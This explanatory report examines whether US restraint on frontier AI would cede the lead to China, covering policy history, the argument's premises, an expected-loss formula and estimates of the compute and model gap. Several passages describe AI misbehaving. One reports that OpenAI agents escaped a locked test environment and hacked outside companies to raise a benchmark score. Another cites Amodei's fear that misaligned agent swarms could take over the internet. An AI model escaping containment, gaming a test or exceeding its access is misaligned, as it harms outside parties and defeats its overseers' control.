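# Would American restraint on AI hand China the lead? The premises of the argument

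## What is the argument, and who makes it?

When someone in the United States proposes slowing or restricting AI development, a common reply is that China would carry on and take the lead, or more simply, "if we don't build it, they will". Even someone who believes AI is dangerous can conclude that America should build it fast, because a rival would otherwise build it first and put it to worse use.

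President Donald Trump made the argument briefly on 13 September 2026, when a journalist asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Bessent had been saying much the same since at least June, when he named China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

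### Models, chips and companies

The dispute concerns large AI models, which are programs that developers train on huge quantities of text, code and images. These models can write, program, carry out research and operate a computer with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time make up the frontier. Most of them come from a handful of American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the company once known as xAI. Meta also competes with them. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify.

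In this debate, the lead is a length of time. If Chinese models can do today what American models could do six months ago, the American lead is six months.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run their models. In May 2026, Anthropic called it the most important ingredient for frontier models and credited the American advantage in it partly to export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. A company short of chips can still gain ground by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly by doing this without permission.

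### The policies that count as restraint

Restraint here means any policy that makes American AI developers advance more slowly than they otherwise would. The lightest measures are disclosure and testing rules that require a company to publish its safety plans, report accidents, or let outsiders examine a model before release. A waiting period between models is stricter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed one in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, a company would have to hold a new model back for a time before using it to build the next.

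Limits on data centres restrict compute rather than models, and the people who want them often have no view on AI safety. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) describes state lawmakers introducing such limits at a record pace because communities object to electricity costs, water consumption and noise. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order requiring developers who seek state permits to make binding commitments, including on energy prices, environmental protection and local jobs. Trump has directed his warnings about China at opponents of data centres as well as at people who want to slow AI itself.

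The strictest form of restraint is a pause, in which developers stop training more capable models altogether. Since the summer of 2026, many people have preferred to talk about "pacing", which is easy to confuse with pausing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a comparison by the researcher Daniel Eth, in which pausing is stepping on the brakes and pacing is refusing to bolt a rocket engine to the back of the car. The rocket engine stands for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Pacing of this kind could leave progress as fast as it is today, but it is still restraint as this report uses the word, because developers would go faster without it.

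Any of these policies can be unilateral, meaning the United States adopts it whatever China does, or mutual, meaning both countries accept it on terms that each can check. The China argument is an objection to unilateral policies. Many advocates of a full pause want a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that China would also sign. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, instead recommends that the United States consider regulating its own developers first and then try to extend the rules abroad.

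### From the 2023 pause letter to the 2025 moratorium

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The argument that American restraint would hand China the lead was circulating that same spring. *Fear not the Chinese bots*, from Nonzero, a newsletter critical of the argument, quotes a Microsoft executive who told a reporter that Americans should first ask whether China would slow down too. The executive did not believe "for a moment" that it would, and compared the contest to the Cold War with Russia. Nonzero labeled the argument "Because China", called it a standard reply, and noted that people were already using it against ordinary regulation as well as against a moratorium on research.

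By 2025 the wider use had reached the White House and Congress. Abiri (2025) collects examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In a speech at the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. In March, when advising the government on its AI plans, OpenAI wrote of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the Senate commerce committee, under Ted Cruz, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race".

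That month the House of Representatives also passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The moratorium never became law. In 2023 people had used the argument against a halt to the largest training runs. Two years later, the moratorium's supporters used it against state AI rules in general, whether or not a given rule would have slowed work on a frontier model. Abiri, a law professor who tries to refute this reasoning, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight because staying ahead of its rival matters more than anything the oversight could protect.

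### The letter of July 2026

In 2026 the people running the American AI companies began to ask for restraint themselves. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act on a computer over many steps, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its training, and later that AI development might need to slow down while society "harden[ed]" itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

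A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had also signed it. Willison (2026) gives a count of 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technical and political methods needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

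### Amodei's plan and the China objection

Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the OpenAI incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their developers did not intend) would do. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

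He thought the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" at the time. His objection, which did not concern China, was that the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, so nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. By 2026, he thought researchers would know how to use it, and that an additional year or two of study before models reached critical levels of capability might greatly reduce the risk. He also said that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress.

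The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult for competitors to do and would need government support.
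- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The China objection applies to the second step, which would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei's answer was to limit the slowdown. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that American companies could slow down only to an extent "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. If the lead were six months, American companies could together give up less than six months and still be in front.

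A longer lead would therefore allow America a longer slowdown, so the essay asks for measures against China as well as safety measures. Amodei wanted Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. He also asked for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also lists smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres among the targets, and reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof of an American bid for technological hegemony.

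### The American reaction

The leaders of the other laboratories soon agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reproduces their posts, in which Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

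Washington did not follow. Speaking the next day, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" but named none, and he attributed the warnings to "negative forces" raising things that he said would not happen. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) likewise described Washington as in no hurry.

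David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered on different grounds. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he replied that the two companies were the frontier, so if they did not want to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they only had to agree not to. He objected to what they asked of the government in return. They did not need a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", he wrote, and they should not have an approval process that overrode product liability, the law that makes a firm answer for harm its products cause. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them. His argument is against giving the companies special terms, and it does not depend on any view about China.

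Elliot Leavy made the China argument in full in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), published by the British opinion site UnHerd. He argues that a country can win the AI race in two ways, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. One is to reach superintelligence first, which a slowdown directly puts at risk. The other is to supply the open-weight model that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy says China is already ahead there, since users downloaded Qwen three billion times in six months and developing countries are growing dependent on Chinese technology. Amodei's plan requires inspectors inside the laboratory, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model that others have already copied, so Leavy expects the plan to stifle American open-weight models and leave that market to China.

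Other critics attacked Amodei from the opposite side. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race would probably lead to the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Amodei, who was proposing the terms, ran the company that was currently winning. Shultz liked the embedded evaluators but objected to nearly everything Amodei wrote about China, because he thought it would inflame relations with the country whose cooperation on safety America most needs.

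The dispute continued in December. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits, and that Sacks dismissed Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules an industry shapes for its own benefit.

### People who fear AI and still want the lead

People who worry about AI can also worry about China, as Amodei does. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) quotes him agreeing with "Secretary Bessent" that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. His reasons were that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control that American companies were trying to prevent, and that, even if they escaped those risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

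Anthropic had been saying something like this for a while. In its statement on the Paris summit, where Vance warned against regulation, Anthropic listed the need for democracies to keep the lead alongside the risks of AI, and complained of too little urgency about either. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company that December, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that export controls and transparency laws were "not enough". He wanted more restraint at home and more pressure on China, and he thought the pressure would make the restraint feasible.

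The supporters of the 2025 moratorium started from the same rivalry and wanted fewer rules at home. Amodei also uses the argument outside export policy. In his November essay he rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also argued that the technology has great benefits and that careful developers can build it safely. But his case against a full pause includes much the same reply that Leavy had made to him in September. Bauschard, who thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", also accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

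## What has to be true for the argument to succeed?

"If we don't build it, they will" is a prediction about China, and it doesn't imply anything about what the United States should do without further premises. American building would not stop China from building too, so the prediction matters only if it makes a difference who gets there first. The prediction also lacks a date. DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people take the slogan at face value when it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at every kind of intellectual work. Someone replied that it depends on the time frame, because China very likely could not build AGI in a year but probably could if it had a century to itself. The slogan also doesn't describe most of the policies in dispute. Under a testing rule or a waiting period, American companies would still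 build the same models but finish them later.

### The stated premises

With the missing steps put in, the argument has four premises:

1. Restraint would meaningfully cut the American lead.
2. China would use the gap to take the lead itself.
3. A lead in AI is decisive.
4. Chinese leadership would be worse than the risks of racing.

The conclusion is that the United States should reject restraint and instead race, which means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead.

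Premise 1 is true only if restraint would lose the United States enough time to matter, and a rule that takes three weeks off a six-month lead may not do that. Premise 2 is true only if China both can take the lead and wants to. In premise 3, "decisive" usually means what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. Premise 4 is true only if Chinese leadership would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying. That danger includes catastrophe, meaning loss of human control over AI or another disaster of comparable scale caused by AI development.

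### The unstated premises

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion fails if China holds back as well. The argument therefore also depends on the restraint being unilateral and an agreement being out of reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of how often people skip this step. In its invented dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing a pause that both countries would sign, and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. The exasperated supporter ends up suggesting better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and then cheat. The first objection requires evidence about what Beijing wants, and the second requires evidence about whether inspectors could monitor data centres.

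A real exchange went much the same way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The call did not single out any country. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence and warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

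The argument also requires that the United States would keep its lead if it did not hold back. If it would lose the lead anyway, restraint would not be the cause. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* supports this premise by pointing to the chip industry. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the forecast expects China's chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, when it expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) is less confident, and advises policymakers to think about how to avoid falling behind and, above all, to attract foreign talent again. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing models or training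 on their outputs. In that case, a slowdown that gave companies time to secure their models might protect the lead.

Many opponents of restraint assume that a lost lead could never be regained. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, contrasts AI with the Cold War, when the United States could close a missile gap by building missiles faster. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who says that a country which falls behind in AI may find it impossible "to ever catch up", because each generation of AI helps to build the next. But China is behind today, so if no follower could ever catch up, premise 2 would be false and restraint would not endanger America's lead. For the argument to succeed, leads must become permanent only after some future point, when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and American restraint must let China reach that point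 first. Mazarr (2026), in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, is closer to the older view that a country can regain lost technological leadership.

Finally, Americans would have to control what American companies build. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, in which Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, treats the same systems as obedient instruments of a government. Bauschard asks why the United States would still be in charge of an AI strong enough to make every other source of national power irrelevant. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a country holds a decisive advantage only while some person or group in it controls the AI. Even if the AI is obedient, it might answer to very few people. Mateusz, who wrote the LessWrong post *Counter-considerations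 on AI arms races* for the research group Convergence Analysis, worries that a race could concentrate power in a small class of officials and developers and erode the democracy they set out to defend.

### How the premises depend on one another

The argument needs every premise to be true, so doubt about any one of them weakens it. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, premise 2 the same if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 the same if both are true should give all three together a probability of only about 51%. The later probabilities are conditional because evidence for one premise can count against the next.

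Chinese companies that learn from American models through distillation can stay close behind, which makes the American lead look fragile. But if they depend on those models, slowing frontier development in the United States would slow them too. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that the United States might then set the pace for the whole world without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

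*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models the same idea mathematically. The follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan did not measure how much China actually depends on diffusion. But the model does show why the size of the lead alone can't settle premise 2.

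Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. A modest slowdown can erase only a small lead, and a small lead is harder to call decisive. The usual reply is that automated AI research might turn a few months' advantage into an overwhelming one. But AI that improves itself that quickly leaves people less time to check it, so anyone who accepts this reply should raise their estimate of the risks of racing in premise 4.

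### The condition for racing to be better

The comparison is easier to follow with symbols. Take as the baseline a world in which the United States leads and no catastrophe happens, and count the loss there as zero. Let L be the loss if China rather than the United States holds a decisive lead, and C the loss in a catastrophe. Each policy carries some chance of each bad outcome, so its expected loss is:

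(chance of a decisive Chinese lead × L) + (chance of catastrophe × C)

Racing is the better policy when its expected loss is smaller than that of restraint. Moving the Chinese terms to one side and the catastrophe terms to the other gives:

(rise in the chance of a decisive Chinese lead under restraint) × L > (fall in the chance of catastrophe under restraint) × C

If the United States would certainly keep its lead by racing, the whole chance of a decisive Chinese lead comes from restraint. It is then the product of three probabilities, one for each of the first three premises, and the condition becomes:

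**a × b × d × L > r × C**

- a is the chance that restraint opens a gap China could use.
- b is the chance that China then takes the lead.
- d is the chance that the lead is decisive.
- r is the net fall in the probability of catastrophe from restraint.

Any chance that China would win even if America raced is subtracted from the left side, because restraint does not cause it. The quantity r is a net figure because it counts both effects of restraint, which may make American projects safer but also give Chinese projects a larger role.

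Roussel and colleagues reach a condition of the same shape by a different route. In their model two countries compete for superintelligence and each chooses to race or to pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses and still wins causes none, but pausing lowers its chance of winning. Against a rival that races regardless, their algebra rearranges to say that the leader should race too when:

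(fall in its chance of winning if it pauses) × (chance that the rival's AI stays under control) × (winner's advantage) > (fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (loss in a catastrophe)

The first two factors play the same role as a, b and d, and the winner's advantage plays the same role as L. In this model, a country that is far ahead can justify pausing with less fear of catastrophe, because it is likely to win anyway.

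The values of a and r depend on the policy. A disclosure rule might barely change either, while a long unilateral pause could change both a great deal, so an estimate for a pause is not evidence against a disclosure rule.

The condition leaves out the benefits that restraint would delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An opponent of restraint can add the harm from such delays to the left side. How much this harm matters depends largely on how far ahead one looks. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares superintelligence in 2034, with a 50% chance of going well, to superintelligence in 2100, with a 70% chance. It values a good outcome at 10^26 dollars because it counts the whole future. On that scale, waiting 66 years makes little difference, though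 a patient who is ill in 2034 could lose everything by the delay.

The formula also treats a lead as either decisive or worthless, but most leads in technology are neither. One could account for partial advantages by adding a × b × (1 − d) × M to the left side, where M is the smaller loss from trailing a rival who is stronger but not dominant. Some opponents of restraint may care mostly about this smaller loss.

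### Three versions of the argument

For some people the China argument is about ordinary economic and military competition. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* describes a contest with no finish line, in which each country only has to stay ahead of the other. Brookings sets the bar lower, saying that the United States can do without uncontested leadership but must not fall clearly behind. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, thinks that the country whose systems the rest of the world adopts will come out ahead, regardless of who builds the best model first. Leavy's fear of losing the open-weight market is also about this kind of competition.

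This version does not need premise 3 in its strong form, but the loss it describes is moderate, so it cannot justify much extra risk of catastrophe. It is strongest against a rule that costs American companies a lot and makes nobody safer. Lawfare doubts even the economic part, because AI products show few network effects, the advantages that grow as more people use a product and that let an early leader keep its market. On this view, American superiority helps at the margin, and regulators should weigh it like any other benefit.

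The version about world domination has far higher stakes. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that once robots do all the work, growth could reach tens of percent a year. Within at most a decade, he wrote, the leaders' economies would "trounce those behind", and their factories could produce billions of drones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's limits on chip sales partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Here L is enormous, so the product on the left can be large even when the probabilities are modest. But every step of the argument must hold, including the disputed claim that a lead of realistic size would be decisive.

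Other people fear that China would build AI less safely. They assume, as Amodei argues in his November essay, that the chance of disaster is not fixed in advance and depends on how carefully a developer trains its models, examines them and holds them back when something looks wrong. If American companies are careful and Chinese ones are not, American restraint might raise the total risk by letting the careless developers reach dangerous capabilities first. If it does, r is negative, the right side of the condition falls below zero, and racing is the better choice even if L is zero. Premise 4 is hardly needed, because someone who thought a Chinese government with AI would behave no worse than an American one could still make this argument.

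It does need premises 1 and 2, because restraint shifts the risk only if it changes who is at the frontier. It also depends on American developers staying careful while racing, and OpenAI's escaped agents are evidence against that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for making AI do what people intend, draw money and researchers away from safety, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is available for study for only half as long before the next replaces it. These considerations make r positive.

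Even so, r can be negative without anyone being reckless. In Gan's model, two kinds of domestic rule lower the American risk but raise the global one when the follower races. One caps the risk a developer may run each month, and the other makes developers wait before using their newest models for research, much as Amodei proposes. Both slow the leader late, when AI is already very capable and the follower has a chance to catch up. However, the model assumes that the follower learns half as much from a month of safety research as the leader does, which is part of what this version of the argument has to prove.

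### Sliding between the versions

Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" fits all three versions. Amodei's September warning openly combined two of them, careless development and military domination. That is fair, because he describes them as two different possible outcomes. But a Chinese government that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to rule the world, so the two outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

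It is a mistake to combine the probability from one version with the loss from another. China may well top a coding leaderboard for a month, and Chinese world domination would be an immense loss, but multiplying the probability of the first by the loss from the second doesn't give the expected loss from either. This is why Bauschard asks "lead in what?" One country could be ahead in frontier models and the other in robotics, manufacturing or the number of people using AI, and each lead would pose a different threat.

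In conversation, defenders of the argument can switch back and forth between two accounts of what is at stake. If a critic doubts that a six-month lead could be decisive, they reply that markets and drones are at stake in any case. If the critic then asks why market share would justify risking catastrophe, they return to world domination.

Much of this vagueness is older than the current dispute. According to Mateusz, it was unclear for years whether the "AI race" meant a contest for world domination or just another economic competition. In 2023, Altman told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", without saying what that progress would let China do. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the objection that American safety legislation would let China jump ahead was "absolutely correct", shortly after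 describing the prize as "so much economic value, so much military value". He was looking for a way to restrict the dangers and still stay ahead. But a law that requires companies to measure risks would give China very different opportunities from one that stops them from training models.

### Two other ways to divide the argument

Mateusz starts from the world-domination version and asks when an American crash programme would make sense. He uses "DSA-AI" for AI that could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and separates four theses:

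- **Theoretical DSA-AI:** it is possible to build AI that would give one of today's superpowers such an advantage.
- **Beneficial US hegemony:** other things equal, it would be good for the United States to get it first.
- **Practical DSA-AI:** the United States can get it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
- **Race optimality:** trying to get it is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if the attempt provokes its rivals.

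He says people usually argue about the last thesis and treat the other three as background. His own doubts are mainly about the practical thesis.

The first and third theses usefully separate two parts of premise 3. A person can believe that some possible AI would allow world domination but doubt that any country could build it soon enough, and keep enough control of it, to use it that way. The hegemony thesis is stronger than an opponent of restraint needs, since a person can dread Chinese domination without wanting American domination.

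The race thesis, unlike the slogan, includes China's reaction to American racing. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI, so as to act before the advantage became permanent. In the inequality, a catastrophic war that racing provoked would count towards r. Mateusz adds that if the practical thesis is false, both countries could run these risks and end up in a standoff like the nuclear one, with neither holding a decisive advantage.

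Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, control of it is decisive, it matters greatly who has that control, and others are racing or probably will. They express the racing view as a table of payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. After allowing for the dangers of a race and for doubts about decisive advantage, they cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1 and for racing alone to 3. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists.

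Neither list includes a premise like premise 1, because both start from a choice between racing and not racing. Most American proposals fall between the two, so whether the China argument applies to them depends first on how much of the lead they would use up.

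## How large is the American lead, and how much of it would restraint cost?

American developers are ahead by several months in model quality and by nearly two years in compute, but they may not be ahead at all in putting AI to use. A pause on training would use up the lead in models but leave the data centres in place, while a limit on data centres would reduce the lead in compute first.

### The lead in compute

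Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much compute as China. Estimates from late 2026 are somewhat lower. Parrack puts the ratio at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, at roughly seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects six to one for 2027 unless Washington tightens its controls. Rhodium counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, including the American chips they rent in data centres abroad.

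The ratio is much larger for newly made chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. That comparison leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled, so it overstates their current shortage of computing power.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the capacity of a single site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building in satellite photographs, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye then inferred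 which chips those buildings held from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger data centre in China has about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

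In August 2024, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is some 27 months behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. But a comparison of single sites shows mainly how large a model each country could train in one place. It is less informative about the national totals, and it leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas.

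The national totals can be converted into time in a similar way, given a growth rate. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would take ln(R) ÷ ln(3.3) years to grow R-fold. A sevenfold gap would then be worth about 20 months and a ninefold gap about 22, near the top of the one to two years that Alexander gave for a tenfold advantage.

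### The lead in models

In April 2026 the American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) found the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI used a method from the design of school exams, treating each model as a student and each task in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plotted ability against release date and measured how many months separated the best American models from the best Chinese ones. Each additional 200 points on the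 resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds are about 12 times higher.

DeepSeek's own tests put the same model only about two months behind. The two estimates differ because they use different benchmarks. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so scores on private tests are harder to inflate. CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results. Both are good reasons to prefer CAISI's eight-month figure.

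By the summer many observers thought the gap had nearly closed. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a developer adjusts in training). Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the American lead to "weeks".

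CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested K3 within days. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest American models at hacking. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3 did better in a simulated attack on a network, where it got about halfway.

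These results concern hacking, and K3 may have been closer in other fields. Other measurements of hacking ability also put the lead at months. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid 2025. GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February on short tasks, but only one from the previous November on long tasks, where a model has to chain many steps into a complete attack. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on both kinds of task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3. The Chinese models are further behind on long tasks, which are probably the better guide to how much a model could contribute to AI research.

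Press estimates of the American lead rose and fell through the autumn. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model took only 93 days to match an American one.

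Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. A 6% difference in score has no fixed value in months, and on an easy benchmark it can hide a large difference in ability, as the public science questions did for DeepSeek. The 93-day figure refers to one American model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the best American models by 11 to 12 points on another index. Comparisons of open-weight models leave out any better models that Chinese companies keep private. Nearly all comparisons also leave out American models that the public cannot use, so the true lead inside the laboratories may be longer.

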